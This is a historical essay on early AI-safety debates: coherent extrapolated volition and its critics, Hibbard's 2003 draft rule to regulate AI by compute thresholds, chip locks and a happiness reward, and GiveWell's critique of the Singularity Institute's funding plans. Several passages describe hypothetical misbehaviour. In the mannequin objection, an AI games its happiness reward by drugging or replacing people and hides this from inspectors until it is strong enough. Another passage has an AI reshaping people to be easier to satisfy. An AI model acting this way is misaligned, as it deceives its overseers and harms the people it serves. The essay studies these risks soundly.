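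The mailing-list reply comes closer to giving researchers a problem to work on. Humans do not consistently maximize anything, so an AI cannot just copy a person's goals. It has to derive a simpler description from how the person makes decisions. Yudkowsky did not know how to define that derivation formally, but he thought it was the theory's necessary next step. This is a recognizable open problem, though a mathematician would have needed much more before starting work on it.

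### Objections and replies

Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who favoured regulation, thought the essay improved on the institute's earlier guidelines but still objected to most of it. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), he argued that it ignored politics. The plan seemed to depend on the institute building the first true AI, ahead of Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if the institute succeeded, he expected the government to take over the project. By his account, officials had done much the same to George Davida, an engineering professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

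Hibbard's best point is that if people's wishes do not converge and the AI shuts itself down, nothing stops another group from building an AI with a worse goal. Yudkowsky's safeguards protect people from a bad version of CEV but not from competitors, and his essay offers no response to this problem beyond trying again.

Hibbard also thought that the wishes would probably not converge, since the AI can only predict a range of possible futures. Yudkowsky had partly dealt with this in the essay by explaining that the AI did not need to predict a single future or any one person's choices. It might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and that could be enough for what he called emergency first aid. This addresses the worry about prediction better than the one about disagreement, because even a perfect forecast could show people wanting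 incompatible things.

Hibbard also objected that an AI must be extremely intelligent before it can work out humanity's volition, so it needs some other values until then. He doubted that anyone could build such an AI without reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and rewards already express values. Yudkowsky had left the technical side out of the essay, so it contains no reply. Hibbard was less fair when he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a "final" state of human history, since Yudkowsky had called CEV a starting point and did not expect people to use it forever.

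The AI researcher Ben Goertzel worried about a different kind of disagreement in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel, 2005). He supposed that minds tend to settle into one of several very different outlooks as they learn more, and that a person's surroundings affect which one. He did not think that picking the outlook most people would reach on average was a good way to decide the future, and a yes-or-no judge seemed to him too crude to fix it. He suggested that people study the first extrapolation, run a second on themselves as changed by what they had learned, and repeat until the results stopped changing. This would at least involve living people in the decision. But he offered the idea mostly for amusement, because he thought an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI. If he was right, Hibbard's problem would remain, because the first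 superhuman AI would need some other goal to begin with.

Other readers feared coercion. Yudkowsky admitted in the essay that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind, the other 80% might vote to exclude them, and that CEV as he understood it did not rule this out. He thought most people wanted to be better, but called his reasoning for this "worthless". He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He also refused to start with an AI that served each person separately, arguing that this could never be undone, whereas a collective procedure could later decide to become an individual one.

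Russell Wallace, a member of the same mailing list, wanted an escape clause for people who did not wish to follow the rest. Michael Wilson replied in *Re: Extrapolated volition* (Wilson, 2005) that if the clause was a good idea, CEV would add it by itself. But he thought the result would inevitably depend on the starting conditions more than Yudkowsky might like, which is a large concession from a defender because the programmers choose those conditions. Wilson also complained that Yudkowsky was looking for a single perfect solution when humanity might do better to survive with a few problems unsolved.

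### The case for stating a target

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) had advantages as a goal for AI, even though nobody knew how to achieve it. Anyone who builds a very powerful AI has to give it some goal, and without an agreed one, they will probably use their own. CEV would instead base the goal on everyone's values, without requiring the programmers to decide what is right. Otherwise, they would have to write down every human concern, and any they forgot would be lost.

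Yudkowsky also hoped that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give people less reason to fight over who built the AI. He imagined members of al-Qaeda writing an AI and asked what advice he would give them. They would never agree to follow his values, but he could advise them to distrust their present opinions and extrapolate what everyone would want on reflection. They would want him to do the same, since each side would expect reflection to prove it right. This argument gives enemies a reason to treat each other fairly, which few proposals for an AI's values did. However, it works only on people who admit that they could be wrong, and it does not tell them which version of CEV to build.

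Yudkowsky did not think CEV was a necessary first step. He called arguing about an AI's goals "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution" and said he was writing the essay because he had a duty to disclose his plans. Researchers could work on keeping an AI's goals stable without knowing what those goals would be. He still held to the principle behind CEV. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that programmers should not give an AI their own favourite ideas, and called this the first, middle and last thing he said about Friendly AI.

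### CEV in the work of 2025 and 2026

Recent researchers mostly cite CEV as an ancestor or as an example of what to avoid. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time and information would come to agree. Leibo and colleagues see no good evidence for this, and would rather design AI for communities that go on disagreeing, with local norms and ways of managing conflict. Their criticism is slightly too strong, since Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent. But in that case CEV does nothing, so it is of little use to someone who expects lasting disagreement. Leibo and colleagues also object to giving an idealized wish priority over the ones people actually express, and this objection applies even if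 people would agree.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) count CEV among the precursors of their proposal to build AI that actively helps people flourish. But they do not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and they want an approach developers can use on present systems with many different users.

The distinction between what people choose and what they would choose on reflection has lasted better than the procedure. Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often reward flattery even though they say they want the truth. In CEV's terms, this training captures the raters' decisions but not their volition. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) discuss one remedy, asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. This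 is roughly the example of Fred and his boxes, applied to one fact at a time. They consider it an improvement, but would rather check a model's accuracy against the world than against anyone's preferences, however well informed.

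## The case for regulation: Bill Hibbard's draft rule, 2003

Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had written *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002). He agreed with Yudkowsky that the safety of a very intelligent machine would depend on its goals, and that a ban on AI would fail. But he did not think that the people who knew how to build an AI would be the ones to choose its goals.

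### Who chooses an AI's values

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs, and thought many of them would want AI to benefit everyone. But he did not expect them to keep control of their ideas, because companies and governments would read, commission or buy the research, and a government might seize it. Companies and governments would also own the hardware. The most powerful AIs, he wrote, would run on computers costing $5 billion rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

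A company would then give its AI the goal of making a profit, and a government would give its AI the goal of gaining political and military power. Hibbard worried most about AIs that could form close relationships with huge numbers of people. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he explained that a human can know only about 200 others well, whereas a machine that knew everybody could predict and manipulate a whole country's politics. The 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a conversation with the Singularity Institute's director, calls the kind of machine he feared a "1% machine", meaning one that serves the most powerful 1% of humanity.

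Hibbard thought that only an elected government could force organizations to build AIs that protect everyone's interests, as it already forces them to make safer cars and household chemicals. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He also thought that governments would act only under public pressure, because lobbyists usually decide the issues the public ignores. He therefore thought the first job was to build a public movement like the environmental and consumer safety movements.

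The argument about hardware has held up well, since a few very large companies now own most of the computers that train the most capable AIs. The argument about government is weaker, because Hibbard counted governments among the owners with dangerous goals but also relied on them to fix the problem. He expected the movement to resolve this conflict, but voters have less influence over secret military projects than over car safety. He answered that wealthy, open societies have plenty of whistleblowers, so nobody could hide an intelligent machine for long.

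### The exchange of May 2003

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued about AI goals in December 2002. Hibbard wanted to build AIs by reinforcement learning, with human happiness as the reward. Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover if its programmers had made a philosophical mistake and happiness wasn't what people really wanted.

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted his critique to two mailing lists, one of them SL4, where followers of the institute discussed its ideas. Some members had already objected to regulation when discussing testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee. Besides the political argument, Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines did not define words such as "valid" and "good", so a company could define them to suit itself.

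Yudkowsky replied within a day. He admitted that his theory was incomplete, but said the guidelines were never meant to constrain unwilling programmers. He would be astonished if he could get even eager programmers to understand the method, and he saw no chance of forcing it on opponents. He argued that no guidelines he wrote would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to write them themselves.

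He also thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong people. Few people want to destroy the world, so he thought the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. Anyone skilled enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it fair ones, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would choose to do "something so small and mean" as maximize profit. Anyone less skilled would get an AI that did something nobody had asked for, so people who fought over an AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

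Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered the next day.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; an intelligent system understands long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Efficient algorithms matter too, but nobody can keep essential ones secret from powerful organizations |
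| No AI will improve itself rapidly, so there will be no decisive "first" AI | He did not see where Yudkowsky got this, and pointed to his book's account of how AIs evolve |
| Giving an AI any chosen morality is easy | He never said that building a safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe | They regulate nuclear power plants; regulating AI will not be simple, but without it AIs will be unsafe |
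| Some choices about an AI's values matter to society, and officials can understand them | Yes: an AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

Several of these answers only deny that he had said such a thing, but the sixth is a real disagreement. Yudkowsky thought an AI built for profit would most likely be a disaster for its owners too, so voters had no conflict of interest to settle. Hibbard thought the owners might well get what they wanted. If he was right, an AI could be technically sound and still be bad for most people, and better theory would not prevent this.

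The third assumption matters even more for policy. Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that improve themselves too fast for anyone to react. He conceded that if an AI could not improve itself that fast, and officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". On 23 May Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later criticized coherent extrapolated volition, suggested that the dispute was between people who expected a "hard takeoff" (a sudden jump in an AI's abilities) and people who expected a gradual one, in which regulation and careful review might be useful.

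Hibbard accepted much of this on 26 May. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the singularity would come several years or decades after them, because a machine would need long experience of the world to use its intelligence well. In the meantime, machines would begin to surprise people. He expected politicians to react by either banning AI or regulating it, since they would no more leave it unregulated than they would nuclear power. He considered a ban impossible to enforce.

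He also replied to some common objections. To the complaint that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs, he said that the Manhattan Project had employed government scientists, and that it would be up to designers to convince the regulators. To the worry that rules would slow down only the projects that obeyed them, he said that outlaws would be slowed by having to hide their computers and staff, and that the United States could outspend them. The federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion, and he could imagine a public project for safe AI on a comparable scale. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate, a situation he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would stay richer than dictatorships and learn to work together.

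Hibbard did not want a law in 2003 because he thought regulation would be counterproductive while researchers were still experimenting and nothing approached real intelligence. He thought people should begin the political preparation early and regulate later, which is close to what Kingdon would have advised.

That same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that Hibbard believed would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that every previous advocate of regulation had failed this challenge, and that he had often heard people call for regulation in general but never propose a specific rule.

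### The draft rule

Hibbard posted a draft rule on 29 May. He said he had no practical experience of politics, law or security, and that professionals would have to improve it. The one-sentence rule applies to every machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine must start learning with "human happiness" as its only reward.

He defined a system as learning if its responses to inputs change over time, and human happiness as whatever a recognition program detects in people's faces, voices and body language after experts in human behaviour have trained it with examples. He wanted N to be high enough to leave ordinary applications unregulated but low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a human, and guessed that it should be about 10¹⁵. A harmless learning program that needed more speed could get an exemption, with inspections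 to check how its owners were using it. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines at or above the threshold. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with private contractors, several competing designs and enough money to tempt talented people away from illegal work. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design.

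The less strict version would also allow licensed projects outside government. Inspectors would work within each project's design team, and the designers would have to prove to them that the AI complied.

To catch illegal projects, Hibbard focused on things that are hard to hide, starting with the few factories that make computer chips. He proposed that manufacturers build a lock into every chip faster than N/M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000. The lock would detect when someone had joined many chips into a large cluster to work on a single problem, and shut them down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Hibbard opposed a similar lock that the computer industry was then discussing to protect copyright. Governments could also ban open sales of chips above N/M and reserve them for inspected computing centres. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many experts,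 who can be bribed or fall out with each other.

Treaties would extend the system abroad. They would forbid military use of learning machines faster than N and set up international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate regulation and inspection.

The draft clearly meets the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge. It has a threshold, a duty, exemptions, inspectors and a way to find offenders. It was very specific compared with most political writing about AI at the time, and a legislator's staff could have started work on it. Whether it would have made a safe outcome more likely depends mainly on the happiness clause.

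### Working the numbers

If M were 1,000, the fastest chip anyone could buy freely would perform N/M = 10¹⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 10¹² operations per second. An owner would need 1,000 of these chips to reach N, and could legally run 999 of them together without a certificate. If M were 10,000, the limit would be 10¹¹ operations per second, and it would take 10,000 chips to reach N.

These limits looked generous in 2003. Hibbard thought chips would stop improving at about 10¹² operations per second. He linked to a photograph of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world, to show the kind of place where machine intelligence would first appear.

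| Machine | Operations per second | Compared with N |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at the limit, with M = 1,000 | 10¹² | one thousandth |
| Earth Simulator, 2003 | 4 × 10¹³ | one twenty-fifth |
| Hibbard's threshold, N | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| One Nvidia B200, an AI chip announced in 2024 | about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 times |

Under the rule, a single modern AI chip would therefore count as a regulated machine, and it would be 2,250 times faster than a chip anyone could buy freely. Companies now install hundreds of thousands of such chips. Taken literally, the rule would today cover a university group that trains a small image classifier on one chip, unless it got an exemption.

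The B200's figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for AI. With the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, the chip performs only about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, roughly the speed of the whole Earth Simulator and well below N. The draft did not define a mathematical operation, so a manufacturer could have argued for whichever figure it preferred. A regulator could easily define the term and raise N, but the example shows how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date.

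The chip lock also didn't cover slower chips, which could be combined, as one of Hibbard's own "wild cards" shows. He imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers. A PlayStation 2 could perform about 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, so a million of them could perform 6 × 10¹⁵, six times N. But each console was far below N/M and would have had no lock. Connecting a million consoles well enough to train an AI would have been extremely difficult, which is some protection. In another wild card, an AI project reaches human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. The threshold would miss that project, since one freely sold chip could run it.

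The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the total computation used to train a model, whereas N is a speed. A machine running at N, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need 10¹⁰ seconds, about 317 years, to reach the European total. Ten thousand such machines working together at full speed would need 12 days.

Hibbard's limit therefore applies to hardware as soon as someone uses it for learning, however briefly. The European threshold applies to the resulting model, regardless of how fast the computers are. This is an advantage once training has finished, because a company can copy the model onto much slower machines, and Hibbard's rule might not cover the copy if it no longer learns. A limit on computer speed has the advantage that inspectors can check it before anyone has trained anything. The consequences also differ, since the European threshold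 brings duties such as notifying regulators and assessing risks but does not tell developers what goals to give their AI.

### Happiness and the mannequins

Yudkowsky objected to the draft's goal on the day of the draft, and Hibbard quoted the objection in his answer. An AI rewarded for signs of happiness could give everyone a euphoric drug, or replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that smile, sound happy and have happy body language. The AI would seem to work well, even to an inspector, for as long as it was too weak to do this or thought it would lose the fight.

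Yudkowsky wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows" and that Hibbard's draft had just shown how a well-meant law could kill everyone. The draft was close to what Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001, that lawmakers would insist on goals an AI could not doubt. He added that if he were inclined to regulate anything, he would prohibit Hibbard's kind of AI. Hibbard retorted that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

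Hibbard thought the objection described a stupid machine. An intelligent one, he argued, would build a model of the world and learn that human happiness comes from things like family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that drug addiction leads to misery. A baby starts by liking warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recorder.

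The example of his wife is appealing but proves little. Evolution and upbringing had given Hibbard many other reasons not to replace her, whereas his AI would start with only one. A machine could fully understand that people hate the idea of being replaced by dolls and still choose the dolls, if its reward came from smiles. Knowing more about the world helps it achieve its goal but does not obviously change the goal.

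Hibbard gave a better answer in 2005. He said his critics were assuming that humans could recognize happy humans more accurately than a superintelligent machine could, which he called absurd. He expected the machine to keep relearning how to recognize people and their expressions, especially once technology made it possible to alter them. Yudkowsky repeated the objection in his draft for Bostrom and Cirkovic, this time using the example of tiny pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of contradicting himself by describing an AI intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky quoted the accusation in *Magical Categories* and maintained his objection.

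Hibbard was right that a good recognition program would reject crude dolls. But the program has to learn from examples what counts as a happy human, and those examples all come from a world in which nobody can manufacture near-humans, so they do not determine how it should classify things that no expert has seen. Relearning does not remove this problem, because somebody or something still has to decide which new classifications are correct.

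In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) gave up the idea for a related reason. He accepted that an AI rewarded for human satisfaction would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to work by the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still considered the smiley-face argument an error but said that it no longer mattered. Yudkowsky's 2003 remark about drugs had come much closer to identifying Hibbard's mistake than the mannequin example had.

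If Congress had passed the draft in 2003, the law would have required every powerful AI project in the United States to use a goal that Hibbard later rejected. Nine years would probably have been enough time to amend the law, but only because no AI came close to human intelligence in the meantime. The retraction showed that Yudkowsky had been right to ask in December 2002 how the design would recover from a philosophical mistake.

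The retraction does not affect the rest of the draft. The threshold, chip controls, inspectors, licences and treaties would work the same way if another safety standard replaced happiness, or if the only requirement were to show inspectors the design. Yudkowsky's mannequin objection applies only to the happiness clause, so his case against the enforcement measures depends on his more general claims that officials cannot judge an AI's design and that the first dangerous AI will arrive too suddenly for them to try.

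### What happened to the draft

Hibbard posted his draft to a mailing list whose members mostly opposed regulation, and no legislator seems to have taken it up. His 2005 essay repeated the political case without the numbers and added a proposal for public funding of research and development, so that projects that obeyed the rules could outcompete those that did not.

The following year he tried to get the subject onto the programme of the institute's first Singularity Summit. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and Regulation of AI*, pointed out that the speakers included Bill McKibben, who wanted to prohibit the new technologies, but apparently nobody who wanted to regulate AI. He suggested James Hughes, a bioethicist. He also submitted a question asking Yudkowsky how anyone would enforce the institute's design except through government, if the institute did not intend to build the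 first AI and take over the world before governments could react. The question is fair because the institute's approach otherwise depended on every leading project choosing to be careful.

Hughes made the case for regulation elsewhere. In a talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he proposed licensing machine minds to use capacities as dangerous as cars or weapons. Democratic governments would control the most dangerous capacities, the equivalents of bombs. Legislatures could have created such licences, but no machine minds existed at the time.

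Hibbard had little more success with the press. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a page that lists his work, includes a letter on superintelligent machines that the *New York Times* printed in 2008, but lists a 2010 op-ed, "AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices", only as submitted. His technical work was better received. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for the best safety paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and he became one of its research associates. The paper was about designing an AI to avoid unintended behaviour, an approach that had replaced his idea of rewarding a machine for human happiness.

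### Other proposals before 2013

Several other writers proposed ways for governments or scientists to deal with advanced AI, usually in less detail than Hibbard. Bill Joy's 2000 article in *Wired* was by far the most famous. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described it as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Scientists could have acted on part of Joy's proposal, which asked them to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on the most dangerous technologies. The rest required governments to agree on a ban and verify it, and Joy looked to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as models. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), among other critiques, called relinquishment unrealistic. No government gave up AI research, and the US Department of Defense remained its largest funder, according to Hibbard's 2005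 essay.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made recommendations about a wider range of dangers, those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He called for more research, noting that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about these risks, and for an international framework to share the costs of reducing them. He also thought powerful states should be ready to use force, as a last resort, against a country that insisted on developing a catastrophic technology without adequate regulation. He discussed this at length for nanotechnology, but not for AI.

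Bostrom gave the opposite advice on AI. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he wanted to promote superintelligence because it could help with other risks. He thought it had dangers of its own, but that people would have to face those sooner or later. This is close to Yudkowsky's selective support, except that Bostrom also wanted to slow some technologies. A government that followed the paper in 2002 would have had good reason to regulate nanotechnology and perhaps to fund AI. In 2006 Hibbard noted that he knew of nothing by Bostrom that advocated regulating intelligent machines.

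Universities and donors could act on the call for research, and to some extent they did. Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom in 2005. The recommendations that needed governments fared best where a programme already existed. For example, Bostrom suggested more money for tracking asteroids, and in 2005 Congress told NASA to search for smaller ones, but astronomers had been campaigning for this long before his paper. They had telescopes, a list of objects to find and a cost estimate, while nobody had anything comparable for AI.

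Richard Posner, a US federal judge, included superintelligent machines among the dangers in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He wanted governments to weigh such risks by cost-benefit analysis even when the probabilities were very uncertain, and proposed that a federal board review scientific projects that might go disastrously wrong. Congress or the president could have created the board. The idea was politically plausible, since in 2004 the US government set up an advisory board on biological research that could help people make weapons, though it set up none for AI. Biologists had already published experiments that alarmed security officials, while an AI board would have had no obviously dangerous project to review.

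In *Accelerating AI*, John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that the government should fund the institute's goal of "friendly AI", partly because more intelligent machines would help people assess the risks of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He considered both relinquishment and regulation infeasible because AI was so central to military power that holding it back would "empower the worst nations on earth". He suggested that the government award grants through panels of computer and cognitive scientists, much as the US National Institutes of Health do for medicine. The panels would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards.

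Of these proposals, McGinnis's would have been the easiest to carry out. It needed no treaty, new police powers or statutory definition of intelligence, and a science agency could have started a small programme within its existing budget. It would also have avoided Yudkowsky's objection to Congress, since researchers rather than legislators would have judged the designs. But grants do nothing about projects that do not apply for them. They might also speed up AI in general more than they improved its safety, a weakness of selective support from any funder. No agency started such a programme before 2013. McGinnis was still asking for the grants, along with green cards for foreigners with doctorates, in a later Law & Liberty article, *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

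Goertzel's "AI nanny", which he described in a 2012 article, was the most ambitious of these ideas. He asked whether humanity should build an AI somewhat more intelligent than people and give it worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent anyone from developing dangerous technologies, including more powerful AIs, until people understood the singularity better. Its programming would stop it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence and make it hand over power after a set period, perhaps 200 years. Governments would have had to agree to the plan, and researchers would first have had to build a safe AI more intelligent than people, the problem the nanny was supposed to give them time to solve.

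## The objection that there was little to fund, 2011 and 2012

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advised donors. It had until then concentrated on areas such as international aid, but its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, debated its work with one of its donors that spring, and published a long critique in May 2012.

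Karnofsky complained that the institute had no plan for using more money, that its existing plan was wrong, and that its team was unproven. Only the first complaint is about missing proposals.

### No plan for the money

The staff described a wide range of work in the February interview, according to Karnofsky's notes. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals, and a group of visiting fellows was working on how to model friendliness. The president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as diet.

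All this cost about $500,000 a year. Four full-time employees earned $226,000 between them, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. The staff estimated the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given $250,000, between a third and a half of the total.

Karnofsky asked whether the institute would expand if it had much more money. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and promising hires, and were thinking about better living and working quarters. Vassar's panel needed money but might not become part of the institute. Once the staff had the groundwork and the right team, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year.

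A donor could learn from this that $500,000 kept the institute going and that several million might one day pay for an AI, but not what an extra $100,000 would do in the meantime. The only project short of money covered subjects like nutrition. Karnofsky reasonably concluded that the institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

The institute's accounts are consistent with this. After the interview, its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, wrote to Karnofsky that the institute had received $631,794 in 2009 and would report a higher figure for 2010. The later figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization's database of charity tax filings.

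| Year | Income | Contributions | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $631,794 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 | $270,229 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 | −$9,388 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 | $319,847 |

Most of the remaining income came from the Singularity Summit. The 2012 total also includes $332,324 from selling assets, in the year the institute sold the Summit. Without that income, the institute would have ended the year with a small loss.

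The institute was much smaller in earlier years. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, shows that the institute finished 2004 with about $32,000. Three donors gave $323,000 in 2007. The institute ran a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008.

When Karnofsky asked about its plans, the institute had just taken in $270,000 more than it had spent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, agreed that it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. In a May 2011 phone call, later published (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he said the obvious next step was to work out how more funding could speed up the search for answers.

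The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 set out three strategies: solve open research problems, attract people and money, and run the organization better. It also described what would happen at two levels of funding. If donations stayed the same, Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to research, and the institute would recruit four to eight unpaid or part-time associates.

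 An extra $500,000 a year would pay for these things:

- two more full-time researchers
- a two-week summer programme for students who did well in mathematics and computing olympiads
- large prizes for solving important problems
- research visits by professors on sabbatical
- workshops on AI, perhaps with other organizations

This was an improvement, since a donor could now see roughly what a given sum would buy. But the plan did not include a price for each item or a way to judge its success. At the salaries reported in February, two researchers would have cost between $72,000 and $160,000, which would have left well over $300,000 for items without a price. None of the plan's strategies involved asking a government to do anything.

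Another difficulty with the prizes was that the institute had not yet precisely stated the problems it proposed to reward people for solving. Clarifying them was the first task on its research list. A reader pointed this out in the online discussion of the plan, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), and suggested publishing well-defined problems before offering large sums for them. Another reader, who had found the GiveWell interviews disappointing, gave the institute $500 after seeing the plan. The donation was very small, but it is direct evidence that the lack of a plan had put off at least one donor.

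Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, went further in 2012 with *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series that described individual projects and estimated their costs. The first project, posted about two weeks after Karnofsky's critique, was a scholarly online encyclopedia of AI risk. Muehlhauser estimated that it would cost $462,000: $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for outside researchers and writers over two years, and $30,000 for the website.

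Muehlhauser also described a recent grant of $20,000 from the institute to the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write an introduction to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how a rational agent should make choices. The paper had to appear in one of ten named journals. This was a fundable proposal, but the only test of success was whether a good philosophy journal would accept the paper, and a donor would still have to believe that decision theory made AI safer.

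Other projects aimed to influence people. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012) proposed talking with scientists whose work might lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), and named Josh Tenenbaum, Shane Legg and Henry Markram as examples.

Commenting on the series, Kaj Sotala pointed out that almost any use of money can sound attractive by itself, so a donor needs to know whether it beats the alternatives. Another commenter wanted large-scale government funding and had started a website for a political action committee to campaign for it. A third doubted that the institute's managers could handle more than about twice their current funds, and warned that government money brings burdensome reporting requirements. Twice the institute's 2011 income would have been about $1.9 million, less than the several million a year that the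 staff thought a project to build a Friendly AI might cost.

By the summer of 2012, the institute had largely answered the complaint that it had no use for more money, at least for sums up to about half a million dollars. It could have answered much sooner, since Muehlhauser said his list of the institute's research problems took him 16 hours to write.

### Objections to the plan itself

In the May 2011 call, Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether the institute had produced anything likely to make AI safer. Tallinn said its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted more practical tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally.

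Karnofsky thought it was too early for such tools. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before computers existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He felt like a patient with a terminal disease who would look for a cure even if the timing was bad.

The Facebook comparison is a stronger objection to *Creating Friendly AI* than to the institute's work on decision theory. Nobody could have designed a social network in 1936, but in that year Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer that nobody could yet build, and his theory turned out to be very useful. The institute's work on decision theory attempted something similarly general. *Creating Friendly AI* was closer to designing Facebook, because it set out detailed layers of goal design for a machine whose construction was unknown.

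Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-wrote a research agenda of his own, had a more basic doubt. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one very different from what they expected, and that the steps they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who thought the institute's work could not be useful had to prove it.

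Tallinn's reply is a good reason to worry about AI, but it does not show that a particular research programme will help. If Amodei was right about the concepts, the research would have studied the wrong thing, and donors would have learned only its cost from a detailed budget.

Karnofsky and Tallinn continued their discussion by email until late June, mostly about whether a very powerful AI has to act on its own. Karnofsky imagined one that worked like Google Maps. It would consider every possible action, predict the result of each from a fixed set of data, score the results by what the user wanted, and display the best one. Tallinn worried that the prediction step might itself have dangerous side effects. He also thought someone could easily connect the system to a simple "master" program that carried out its suggestions. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the system for what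 data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Tallinn summarized Karnofsky as at least 99% confident that the first AI of this power would be such an adviser, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AI. Tallinn gave all this less than a 10% chance, just because so many things had to be true together. If the three conditions are independent, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for all of them to hold 99% of the time, which supports his objection. Karnofsky accepted the summary as close enough, but it left out the outcome he thought most likely, in which people using more specialized AIs would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built a general one.

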